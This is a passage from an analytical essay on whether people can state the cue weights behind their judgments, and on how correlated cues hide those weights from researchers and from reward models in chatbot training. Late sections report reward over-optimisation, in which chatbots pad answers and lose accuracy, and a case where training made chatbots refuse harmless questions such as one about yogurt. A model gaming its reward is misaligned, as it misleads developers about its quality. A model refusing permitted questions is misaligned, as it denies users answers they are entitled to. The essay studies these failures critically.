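The table can't establish that insight gets worse as the number of cues grows, because the tasks also differed in subject and in who was judging. Such a decline would be a problem for judgments of chatbot answers, which can differ in far more than 13 ways. In a 1992 study by Reilly and Doherty, students assessed possible room-mates, and their stated weights correlated better with their revealed ones when there were 12 cues than when there were six. Harries suggests that the students knowingly ignored many of the extra cues. Adding such cues raises the correlation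 even if people understand no more about the cues they do use.

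## Studies in which people described their own choices well

A gap between stated and revealed weights suggests that a judge lacks self-insight only if researchers measured both sets of weights properly. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that in these studies a statistician and the judge both try to recover the judge's policy, the statistician from the judgments and the judge by looking back. If the statistician gets it wrong, a judge who described the policy accurately will still seem to lack insight.

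Rakow and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by replacing the judge with a formula. The formula used seven cues to estimate the chance that a university would offer each applicant a place. When the researchers analysed its estimates with the regression they used on human judges, they could detect only five of the cues. A person who had followed the formula exactly, and truthfully reported using seven cues, would have seemed to be exaggerating. The Plymouth GPs' results probably contain some of this error, although it doesn't explain why the GPs rated family history almost as highly as cholesterol.

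Judges' descriptions of their own choices can also be inaccurate because of how the question is asked. Rakow and colleagues asked mental health practitioners which of several descriptions fitted the way they decided how urgently to see people. The descriptions drew on familiar aids such as balance sheets and troubleshooting guides. Many practitioners chose ones in which the answer to one question determines what to look at next, or in which strength on one cue can't make up for weakness on another. People who decide this way have no fixed weights to report, so if they are asked to divide 100 points among the cues, their answer will be misleading.

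### Picking out one's own policy

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested self-insight without asking people for numbers. The students in their 1989 study of jobs had stated weights that were rather inaccurate. Reilly and Doherty showed these students policies captured from their own and other people's judgments, and asked them to find their own. The students succeeded far more often than they would have by guessing. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found the same result with students who had judged possible room-mates.

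An invented example shows how someone can fail at stating weights and still pass this test. A student says how much three features of a job matter, and then sees three captured policies:

| | Pay | Location | Interest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student says | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| The student's captured policy | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Another student's policy | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| A third student's policy | 15 | 25 | 60 |

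The student has understated the weight of pay by 25 points and exaggerated the other two, which is the error Slovic and Lichtenstein described. But the student's description is still closest to the student's own policy, with differences totalling 50 points, compared with 80 for the second policy and 70 for the third. If everyone exaggerates minor cues, their numbers will be wrong, but they can still recognise their own policies. Recognition also doesn't require people to convert a vague sense of importance into points.

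The same example shows why passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. If the array had included someone with weights of 50, 30 and 20, the student would probably have picked that policy, which differs from the statement by only 10 points. The test gets harder as the other policies become more alike, and a student who knows one unusual thing about their choices, such as caring a great deal about location, may pass without knowing anything else. Recognition shows that people know something about how they differ from others, but that isn't enough to tell a developer how much a labeller penalises length.

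*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test with 32 British GPs, who tried to pick out their own policies from sets that also described other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the policies captured from their decisions. This is evidence against the view that the stated weights reflect a doctor's self-image better than the captured ones do. However, the doctors may have forgotten the numbers they gave. Doctors with similar training may also have policies that are harder to tell apart than students' tastes in jobs or room-mates.

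### Learning the value of diamonds

In the studies so far, nobody knew the judge's true weights, so the captured ones had to serve as the standard. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, tried to solve this problem by teaching people a rule. Nine psychology students learned to price imaginary diamonds from ratings of their cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, each between 0 and 10. On every trial a student saw the four ratings, typed a price, and then saw the true price and the size of the error. The computer generated the true price from this formula:

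price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + random error

The random error was small, and the four ratings were nearly uncorrelated. After 100 diamonds, each student ranked the four cues and then weighted them by Edwards's method, which starts by giving the least important cue a weight of 10. A student who had learned the rule perfectly would have given colour 10, clarity 20, cut 40 and carat 80.

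John and Edwards used each set of weights to price the diamonds and correlated those prices with prices from the true weights. They included two crude rules for comparison.

| Source of the weights | Correlation with the true rule (median for students) |
|---|---|
| Captured from the student's price estimates | 0.97 |
| Stated by the student as ratios | 0.94 |
| Based on the student's ranking | 0.94 |
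| Carat alone | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 0.76 |

Ranking the cues worked as well as giving them numbers. The students also described the rule better than they applied it. Over the last 50 diamonds, their price estimates typically correlated 0.76 with the true prices, while estimates based only on the carat rating would have correlated 0.84.

But three of the nine students stated inaccurate weights. Their prices show that they had learned the rule, yet all three ranked cut as the most important cue, when carat counted for twice as much. John and Edwards thought these students might have been repeating a common belief about real diamonds. If so, they reported a plausible theory instead of how they had priced the diamonds, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

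Another eight students learned rules in which some of the ratings were correlated. John and Edwards tried eight ways of getting weights from the students. Two asked for trade-offs. In "pricing out", the student named a sum of money worth as much as a standard improvement in each cue. In the other, the student said how large a change in the most important cue would be worth as much as a standard change in each of the others. The remaining methods used rankings, ratios, the students' price estimates, or ratios adjusted for correlations between cues.

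Every method worked for the four students whose diamonds had one strong positive correlation, between colour and clarity. The median correlations with the true rule ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. This was an easy test, because different weights give similar prices when cues are positively correlated. John and Edwards had made the same criticism of an earlier experiment by Schmitt, in which students' stated weights had done as well as captured ones.

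The other four students saw diamonds with two strong negative correlations between their attributes, so that a stone with a good colour usually had poor clarity. Only two of them learned the rule well. One gave accurate weights by every method, while the other had good captured weights but stated weights that were far from the true ones. John and Edwards considered this part of the experiment inconclusive. Unfortunately, the evidence is thinnest for the kind of conflict people often face when choosing between two decent chatbot answers. The more detailed answer, for instance, is usually less concise.

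The experiment had only 17 students, and three of the nine given the simplest task clearly failed, so it is weaker evidence that people are aware of their own cognitive processes than John and Edwards claimed. The students had also spent about an hour trying to work out how much each cue mattered, with the right answer shown on the screen after every attempt. Labellers rarely get a true score for an answer, and nobody asks them to discover a formula. The experiment does show that people who know the weights can report them accurately through rankings and ratio estimates, so asking for numbers doesn't inevitably produce a large gap between stated and actual weights.

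### What "important" means

The diamond ratings all ran from 0 to 10, so the students knew how much each cue could vary. Many studies ask how important a cue is without specifying its range, so the question has no definite answer.

Suppose a labeller takes one point off an answer for every factual error and half a point for every extra 100 words. In one batch, the answers contain zero to four errors and run from 100 to 300 words, so errors can change the rating by four points and length by only one. In another batch, the answers contain at most one error and run from 100 to 900 words, so errors can change the rating by one point and length by four. If the labeller says that accuracy matters far more than length, a researcher who measures influence within each batch will find excellent self-insight in the first and hardly any in the second, even though the labeller used the same rule in both.

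Researchers disagree on whether a cue's weight should reflect how much the cue varies. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compared five approaches, nearly all of which define weight as relative importance but calculate it differently. Researchers in the lens model tradition treat a cue's range as part of its weight. In other approaches, the range affects the scale value (how much of the quality a particular case has), which is separate from the weight. In Shanteau's example, the importance of fuel economy to someone choosing a used car may depend on how much the available cars differ in it. A judge who rates the importance of fuel economy can't know whether the researcher wants to count those differences.

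One remedy is to report the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the rating for each unit of the cue. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends this index, partly because it should stay the same when the correlations between cues change. For the labeller above, the weights would be one point per error and half a point per 100 words in both batches. These weights describe the rule correctly, but they don't show which cue matters more, because their size depends on the units used. Half a point per 100 words is also 0.005 points per word. To compare the cues, a researcher has to choose a range for each and tell the judge what those ranges are. The researcher could ask, for example, whether going from four errors to none would improve an answer more than cutting it from 300 words to 100. Judges make comparisons of this kind in the trade-off methods that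 John and Edwards tested.

The range of cue values probably doesn't explain all of the GPs' errors, because they were rating how much each cue had influenced decisions they had just made. But a doctor thinking about high blood pressure may have been picturing more serious cases than the ones on the screen.

People may also know their weights and prefer not to state them. In 1986 Brookhouse, Guion and Doherty identified socially desirable answering as one source of the discrepancy between stated and regression weights. A job applicant who cares mostly about salary may say that interesting work comes first, and a doctor may not want to admit to ignoring a recognised risk factor. Such answers make self-insight look worse than it is, but a developer who wants to use the stated weights still has a problem, because they misdescribe the person's choices. A recognition test may not help much, since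 people can pick the most flattering policy in the array.

Stated weights can nevertheless predict choices better than captured ones. *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates* (2006) describes an experiment with 14 job attributes. Some participants stated their weights, others judged jobs so that the researchers could capture theirs, and three weeks later everyone chose among hypothetical job offers. The stated weights predicted these choices better if the researchers assumed that good scores on some attributes could make up for a bad score on another, and the captured weights did better if they assumed that good scores couldn't. Captured weights did clearly better in the pay study at Bowling Green, but that comparison used only weighted sums of the cues.

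### Homes and films

The strongest evidence of self-insight comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reported five studies with a total of 1,144 American adults. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options, described in a table of nine attributes, and then reported how they had chosen. Two of these studies used hypothetical rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Everyone saw the same pairs in one, and each person saw a different set in the other. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue taken from viewers' ratings. Participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose, so their choices had a small consequence.

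Morris and his co-authors did not assume that everyone adds up weighted attributes. They modelled the chance of choosing option A over option B as

P(A chosen) = σ(β × Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two options' values on attribute i, wᵢ is that attribute's weight, and β measures how consistently the person follows the rule. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score. The researchers then considered three shortcuts that people might take:

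- basing every choice on one attribute, so that all the other weights are zero;
- counting some attributes equally and ignoring the rest;
- noticing only which option is better on an attribute, without regard to how much better.

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods including the full weighted sum. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to have used each method, then used those probabilities to average the weights. When tested on simulated choosers whose rules were known, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. This result addresses much of Rakow's worry about the statistical estimates. Only 40 per cent of the real participants used the full weighted sum, which researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed everyone used.

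In the reporting stage, participants read a plain description of each shortcut, answered questions to check that they understood it, and said how well it described their choices. To report their weights, they rated each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the ones they had cared about, and named the most important one.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, different pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
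| Number of people | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their method entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who chose by a single attribute could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it, which is real self-knowledge but an easy kind. They made up about half of the sample in the studies of homes, but excluding them lowers the correlations only slightly. Since correlations can mislead, Morris and colleagues also measured the average distance between reported and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

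Participants knew less about their method than about their weights. Their reports were much more accurate than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, but most people still got at least one shortcut wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had into themselves. A developer therefore couldn't find labellers with good self-insight by asking who has it.

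### Watching someone else choose

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own choices much as an observer would. Morris and colleagues tested this in their other two studies by pairing 421 new participants with people who had already chosen homes or films. Each observer saw all 100 of the other person's choices, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. The researchers paid observers a bonus for accurate answers, which the original choosers had not received.

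The choosers still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. That puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reports of their weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films. They were also better than observers at reporting their shortcuts, though by smaller margins.

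So people had some information about their choices that didn't come from the choices themselves or from general beliefs about how people choose. Introspection is the most obvious source, but choosers might instead have remembered earlier decisions about where to live, or relied on a personal theory such as "I can't stand small flats". Morris and colleagues doubt these alternatives for two reasons. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about their own choices. Observers who resembled the chooser demographically, and so might have shared such theories, were no more accurate than other observers. The researchers acknowledge that neither reason is decisive. Inference probably also explains a good part of the choosers' accuracy, since observers did fairly well with homes.

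Few specialists expected these results. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 people who study decision-making and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. Their average guess was 0.44. Three guessed 0.80 and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The same people predicted almost exactly how many participants would report their method correctly, so they weren't pessimistic about everything. The older studies had probably led them to believe that people don't know their own weights.

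### Why the findings differ

Morris and colleagues blame much of the conflict on the old assumption that everyone uses a weighted sum. This may be right for people whose use of one cue depends on another, but it can't explain the GPs' main error. If a doctor looks only at cholesterol and the cues are nearly uncorrelated, an ordinary regression will still give cholesterol a large weight and the others weights close to zero. If that doctor claims to have used ten cues, the claim is wrong whichever model the researcher fits.

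The conflict is also smaller than the two sets of conclusions suggest. These are the average correlations between stated and revealed weights:

| Who chose or judged | Task | Cues | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Jobs, weights stated beforehand | 19 | 0.20 |
| Students | Jobs, weights stated afterwards | 19 | 0.44 |
| American adults | Films | 9 | 0.57 |
| British GPs | Three prescribing tasks | 13 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
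| American adults | Homes | 9 | 0.80 and 0.86 |

By this measure, the doctors described their judgments better than the film choosers did, even though the doctors were reported to have described theirs badly and the film choosers well. The researchers had used different standards. Harries and her colleagues focused on how far the doctors' claims were from their practice, while Morris and colleagues focused on how much better their participants did than chance and the experts' predictions. The correlation also doesn't show how much the doctors exaggerated the importance of minor cues.

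The GPs' expertise might explain why the homes are still an exception, but the students who assessed jobs weren't experts either, and experience made no difference to accuracy with homes or films. The fact that Morris and colleagues named the attributes can't explain it, because the GPs also saw each patient as a list of named cues.

The difference between a judgment and a preference is a more promising explanation. A GP deciding whether to prescribe is trying to get the answer right and has been taught what ought to count, so the doctor has both a ready-made theory to recite and a reason to claim to have followed it. Someone renting a home can ignore the kitchen without embarrassment. But preference alone doesn't guarantee insight, as the students' ratings of jobs show. The number of cues may also matter. So may the instructions from Morris and colleagues, who told participants at the start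 to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

A labeller picks one of two options, as the renters did, but chooses for a stranger and follows written guidelines, which is closer to the doctor's position. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up on an answer to their own question is more like the renter, and might describe their reasons better than a trained labeller would.

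The doctors and renters were shown the cues and did not have to find them. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has to notice unaided that one is 200 words longer or more flattering to the reader. Morris and colleagues think that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it is presented less explicitly. They suggest testing this with subtle visual cues, which are known to shift people's choices in ways that would be hard to guess. If people could report such a shift, they would have to be drawing on something other than a theory of what ought to matter. Length would be a good cue to try with chatbot answers, since few labelling guidelines tell people to prefer the longer one.

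## Whether ordinary comparisons can determine the weights

Longer chatbot answers are often more accurate, because they have room for more of the facts. A labeller who cares mainly about accuracy will therefore choose the longer answer most of the time, and a reward model that relies mainly on length could predict those choices fairly well, depending on how closely length and accuracy are correlated.

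### A model with the weights reversed

Suppose a researcher standardises the accuracy and length of a set of answers so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. A judge scores each answer as 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × length and picks the answer with the higher score. A reward model reverses the weights, with 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for length.

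Let w be the judge's weights, v the model's weights and R the matrix of correlations between the cues. The correlation between the judge's scores and the model's is

r = w′Rv / √(w′Rw · v′Rv)

and the share of pairs on which they prefer the same answer is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here w′Rv is 0.864, and w′Rw and v′Rv are both 0.936, so r is 0.92 and the two agree on about 87 per cent of pairs. If the cues were uncorrelated, r would be 0.32 / 0.68, or 0.47, and they would agree on about 66 per cent.

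Geometrically, each rule in the second formula divides the space of possible differences between two answers with a line. The first answer wins on one side and the second wins on the other. The rules disagree only about pairs that fall between the two lines. When r is 0.92, the angle between the lines is about 23 degrees out of 180, so the rules disagree on about 13 per cent of pairs.

The table gives the agreement for other weights the model might have.

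| Model's weights (accuracy, length) | Cues correlated at 0.8 | Uncorrelated cues | Cues correlated at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 96% | 89% | 85% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 94% | 83% | 74% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 87% | 66% | 49% |
| 0, 1 | 83% | 58% | 41% |

A model that gives no weight to accuracy still agrees with this judge on 83 per cent of pairs when the correlation is 0.8. When the correlation is negative, a model with the weights reversed predicts the judge's choices no better than chance.

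Real judges also make mistakes. If this judge departs from the rule at random on a tenth of pairs, a model with the right weights will predict 90 per cent of the choices and the reversed model about 80 per cent. A developer with both models could tell them apart using a few hundred test pairs, but one with only the reversed model may attribute all its errors to the judge's inconsistency.

None of this explains why training would produce the wrong weights in the first place. Correlated cues make weights harder to estimate, but not impossible. In an ordinary regression, the standard error of a cue's weight is

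SE = (s_y / s_x) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − Rₓ²)(m − k − 1))]

where s_y and s_x are the standard deviations of the judgments and the cue, R² is the share of the variance in the judgments that the equation explains, Rₓ² is the share of the cue's own variance that the other cues predict, m is the number of cases and k the number of cues. With two cues correlated at 0.8, Rₓ² is 0.64, so a researcher needs about 2.8 times as many cases as with uncorrelated cues to reach the same precision. At 0.95 it is about ten times as many. Only at a correlation of exactly 1 is no number enough.

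That assumes the model can measure both cues perfectly, and accuracy is much harder to measure than length. Suppose the errors in the model's measure of accuracy vary as much as accuracy itself does. The weights that best fit the judge's scores are then about 0.21 for the noisy measure and 0.67 for length, close to the reversed weights. Length gets the extra weight because it helps predict the part of accuracy that the noisy measure misses. The model's preferences match the judge's on about 86 per cent of pairs, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change its weights.

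### The flat maximum

Psychologists found the same insensitivity when they tried to predict outcomes. Dawes compared several ways of choosing weights in the five studies where equations also outperformed the judges they were fitted to. "Random" weights have the correct sign but an arbitrary size. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

| What the equation predicted | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases | Best possible weights |
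|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges' study | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges' study | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights predicted the students' grades and the faculty ratings better than regression weights did on new cases, largely because regression also fits the noise in the cases used to estimate the weights. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones. In Libby's bankruptcy study, a single cue, the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of firms correctly, more than the average loan officer did.

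Dawes calls this insensitivity the "flat maximum", a term he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards. A plot of predictive accuracy against the choice of weights is nearly flat at the top, so weights some way from the best ones predict almost as well. This happens because the correlation between two rules is the cosine of the angle between their lines, and a cosine falls slowly at first. Rules 10 degrees apart correlate at 0.98, and rules 20 degrees apart at 0.94.

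Agreement on pairs falls in direct proportion to the angle between two rules. Rules 10 degrees apart disagree on about 6 per cent of pairs, and rules 20 degrees apart on about 11 per cent. In principle, this makes comparisons a better test of weights than correlations are. But when two rules are similar, they disagree mostly on close calls, where a real judge is least consistent.

The choice of weights sometimes matters. Dawes says that differently weighted rules generally correlate highly as long as the cues are not negatively correlated and the weights have the right signs. Equal weights lost a good deal of accuracy in the psychosis study, and they also did poorly with John and Edwards's diamonds, where one cue counted eight times as much as another.

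A flat maximum helps someone building a practical scoring system but hinders someone trying to find out what a judge values. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues against treating it as a "curse of insensitivity", since the builder can choose the version that is cheapest to develop and easiest to use. Birnbaum (1976) concluded that it was hard to say what early research on how people combine cues had established about their judgment, because the equations had fitted well but a high correlation could be misleading.

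### Pigs on paper and in photographs

If cues that vary together hide a judge's weights, one remedy is to vary them independently. A 1978 study of livestock judges by Phelps and Shanteau suggests that this can greatly change how many cues appear to matter. Seven experts rated the breeding quality of gilts, which are young female pigs. Each expert first made 128 ratings from written descriptions in which 11 features varied independently. Two months later, each expert rated eight pigs from photographs and scored each photograph on the same 11 features, doing both tasks twice for a total of 16 ratings. On average, 10.1 features had a statistically significant effect on an expert's ratings of the written descriptions, compared with 0.9 for the photographs.

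Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to correlations among the features of real pigs. A judge may need only one or two features if the rest tend to vary with them. Or the judge may use all 11 as before, but the analysis can't separate their effects.

Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, gives a more mundane explanation, that 16 ratings are too few to detect much. Counting significant cues is also a crude method, because the count depends on the threshold for significance. In a study Beckstead cites, 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe a drug on the basis of eight symptoms, and the average number of symptoms "used" was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 depending on the threshold. When he calculated the size of each feature's effect in the livestock study, 35 of the 77 effects (11 features for each of seven judges) were larger with the photographs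 than on paper. One judge seemed to use all 11 features on paper and none in the photographs, although the median effect was slightly larger in the photographs.

Beckstead is right that the significance tests can't support Phelps and Shanteau's conclusion. But his own figures don't show that the experts used the features equally in both tasks, because effects estimated from so few ratings are unreliable and tend to be too large. Reanalysis also can't separate the effects of 11 features using only eight pigs. Unless an expert scored the features differently the second time, many sets of weights would fit the ratings equally well. We therefore still don't know how many features the experts relied on when they looked at a pig.

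Other studies have compared cases built by researchers with cases whose cues are correlated as they are in real life. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) reviewed nine such comparisons, including the livestock study, and found mixed results. In the bail research by Ebbesen and Konecni, three cues were significant in cases presented on paper and one was significant in court. But when members of the public rated shopping centres, four cues were significant for invented centres and ten for real ones. A study of 19 arbitrators found that the cues it could compare had the same order of importance in 32 hypothetical pay disputes and 208 real ones.

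*Conjoint Analysis on Objects with Environmentally Correlated Attributes* (Moore and Holbrook, 1990) is the study most like the example of accuracy and length. In its first experiment, 62 students rated how likely they were to buy each of 18 hypothetical cars described by five uncorrelated cues. They also rated versions of the same cars altered so that the cues were plausibly correlated. Equations fitted to the two sets gave significantly different weights to two of the cues, yet they predicted the students' ratings of 17 other cars equally well. Two more experiments produced the same result, so the researchers could not have used predictive accuracy to determine which weights were right.

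### When training separates the cues

This matters little to someone who only wants predictions about similar cases. It matters more when people use the weights to choose among the best available options, as in Dawes's story about the Denver police.

In 1974 the department wanted a new bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and his colleague Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. The city adopted the bullet that scored highest, which had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure people seriously.

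Dawes points out that equal weights were a safe choice here, because any sensible weights would have picked one of just eight bullets. Every other bullet had an alternative that was better on one criterion and at least as good on the other. Among those eight, though, more stopping power always meant more harm, so the choice depended entirely on the weights. The two criteria were strictly opposed among these best candidates, even though they went together or varied freely across the whole set.

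Training a chatbot can do something similar, since it removes answers that are worse in every respect and leaves those that trade one quality for another. Training can also change one cue without the other, because a chatbot can easily learn to write longer answers without learning any more facts. Suppose training with the reversed reward model raises length by two standard deviations and lowers accuracy by one. The reward model's score then rises by 1.4, while the judge's falls by 0.4.

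A slightly more general calculation shows how much the wrong weights reduce the improvement from training. Suppose training can change accuracy by a and length by l, both changes are equally difficult, and the total change is limited to a² + l² = 1. The reward model's score rises fastest if the two cues change in proportion to its weights, v. The judge's score then rises by w′v / √(v′v), which is 0.39. Training with the judge's own weights, w, would have raised it by √(w′w), which is 0.82. The chatbot therefore gets 47 per cent of the possible improvement, and 0.47 is also the correlation between the two rules when the cues are uncorrelated. The correlation of 0.92 applied to answers in which accuracy and length rose and fell together, a pattern that training does not have to preserve.

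This kind of failure is usually called reward over-optimisation. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the decline in a chatbot's performance when developers optimise it against an imperfect reward model. The endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment were an early example. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton published a systematic study in which a large reward model stood in for the human judges and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As the researchers optimised harder against a small model, its scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

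*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduced two reward models built in the same way, one with 1.8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They predicted human preferences about equally well but performed differently when used to train language models. The paper concludes that standard preference tests may miss distinctions that matter in training. That fits the example of accuracy and length, although the researchers did not trace the difference to the weight of any particular cue.

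*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a case where the cue is easy to identify. The researchers trained chatbots on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When harmlessness had the most weight, the chatbots began refusing questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals good scores, but a second reward model, not used in training, gave them bad ones. The problem did not arise with another dataset, in which the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct.

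One plausible explanation is that refusals were correlated with harmlessness in the comparisons used to train the first model. A refusal is usually the safer response to a dangerous request, so a model could score responses to such requests well by rewarding any refusal. But refusing to answer a question about yogurt is no safer than answering it. The paper does not report how often the two reward models agreed about ordinary answers, so their disagreement may have been visible before training began.

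A poor chatbot doesn't prove that the reward model's weights are wrong, either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a reward model that ranked every pair correctly trained a worse chatbot than some less accurate ones did. It gave the chatbot's answers nearly equal scores, so the chatbot had little to learn from. Multiplying all of a reward model's weights by a small number would make its scores nearly equal without changing the weights' proportions.

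To find out whether the weights are at fault, researchers have to examine them more directly. Wang, Huo and colleagues took a step towards this by testing whether a reward model's internal features could distinguish between kinds of answers, such as harmful and harmless or wordy and concise. Two models with 2 billion parameters had almost the same average accuracy across six such tests, 74.6 and 74.4 per cent, but on harmlessness one scored 74 per cent and the other 54.5, little better than guessing. A model is unlikely to give harmlessness the right weight if its features barely distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, though being able to distinguish them doesn't guarantee the right weight.

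### Comparisons that tell the weights apart

Comparisons distinguish rival weights most efficiently when the weights predict different choices. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, one answer is more accurate and the other longer in only about 20 per cent of pairs. The reversed model agrees with the judge on 87 per cent of all pairs, but on only 39 per cent of these. A developer who suspects that a model is using length as a proxy for accuracy can therefore learn far more from a hundred such pairs than from a hundred chosen at random. However, finding them requires someone to assess the answers' accuracy first, which is expensive, and pairs chosen to separate accuracy from length may reveal nothing about flattery.

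Targeting pairs on which the reward model is unsure takes less work, because nobody has to name a cue, but it can miss this kind of error. *RightDiff* (2026) trains reward models that write out their judgments. The researchers started with about 109,000 pairs and kept only those on which another language model agreed with the recorded preference. After some initial training, the reward model judged each remaining pair eight times. The researchers kept the pairs it got right between two and six times and used 5,000 of these for further training. But a model that puts far too much weight on length may be wrong about a long, inaccurate answer all eight times, and the filter would then remove the pair that could have corrected it. The filter also removes mislabeled pairs, which a model may get "wrong" every time because its judgment is right and the label isn't, so keeping the pairs it always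 gets wrong isn't an obvious improvement.

Researchers can separate the effects of correlated cues by varying each cue independently. For example, they can make an answer longer without changing its facts, or introduce an error without changing its length. Two versions that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one cue are called a counterfactual pair. If a judge and a reward model respond differently to the longer version, they weigh length differently, regardless of how the cues were correlated in the original data.

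If researchers combine every value of every cue, some cases may be very unlike anything the judge has seen. In Dhami and colleagues' review, only two of the 76 policy-capturing studies that combined cues this way removed unrealistic cases. Moore and Holbrook compromised by allowing some correlation between the cues, but less than exists among real cars. *On the Creation of Acceptable Conjoint Analysis Experimental Designs* (Steckel, DeSarbo and Mahajan, 1991) proposed a statistical method for avoiding unrepresentative cases.

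This objection is weaker for reward models than for doctors or pig experts, because training can produce combinations of cues that were rare in the comparisons people made. Developers need to know how judges would rate a long answer with almost no content, even if no person would have written one.

More varied responses also help, provided the added variation doesn't make the cues more correlated. By the formula for the standard error, doubling the spread of a cue halves the uncertainty about its weight if everything else stays the same. But adding very short, poor answers and very long, excellent ones would strengthen the correlation between the two cues as well as increase their spread. Answers from several chatbots are more likely to include some that are accurate and brief, or long and wrong.

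*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends comparisons that cover the responses a chatbot is likely to give after training. Nobody can list these responses in advance, and even unlimited comparisons would provide no information about the kinds of response they leave out. Christiano and colleagues partly solve this problem by collecting new comparisons during training. If a chatbot has begun to pad its answers, the new comparisons will include the long, inaccurate answers that the original data lacked. But judges need to see these beside shorter answers. If training has lengthened every answer by the same amount, comparing the new answers only with one another will again reveal nothing about the weight judges give to length, so it makes sense to include some older answers too.

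## Whether stated priorities match what people reward in AI responses

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI answers, which includes the question about South Africa's president. The researchers recruited 1,500 people online in late 2023. After a survey of their priorities, each person had about six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or something controversial. In each conversation, they wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four models side by side, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike most paid labellers, they had no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

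Kirk and colleagues noticed that the reasons people gave for a choice correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated in the survey. But both of these are statements, and either could differ from how people rated the answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the priorities with the ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using a form of policy capturing on 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated. In simplified form, their equation is

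rating = c + m + p + Σ (βₖ + γₖsₖ) xₖ

- c stands for everything that the answers in one conversation share, including the prompt and how generous the rater is.
- m and p allow for the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen.
- xₖ is how much of feature k the answer has, in standard deviations.
- sₖ is how important the rater said the matching attribute was, relative to the other attributes.
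- βₖ is the feature's weight for someone with an average priority, and γₖ is how much the weight rises with each standard deviation of priority.

People rated most attributes as important, so the analysis used relative priorities. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing each had an average importance rating between 87 and 90 out of 100, while reflecting the person's own values averaged 54.

If people's stated priorities match their ratings, γ should be positive. Like the recognition tests, this measures whether people know how they differ from one another, not whether one judge's stated weights match their revealed weights. γ could therefore be positive even if everyone exaggerated the importance of creativity.

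### Three measures of the same attribute

To estimate γ, a researcher has to measure how factual or creative each answer is. Chen and colleagues did this in three ways.

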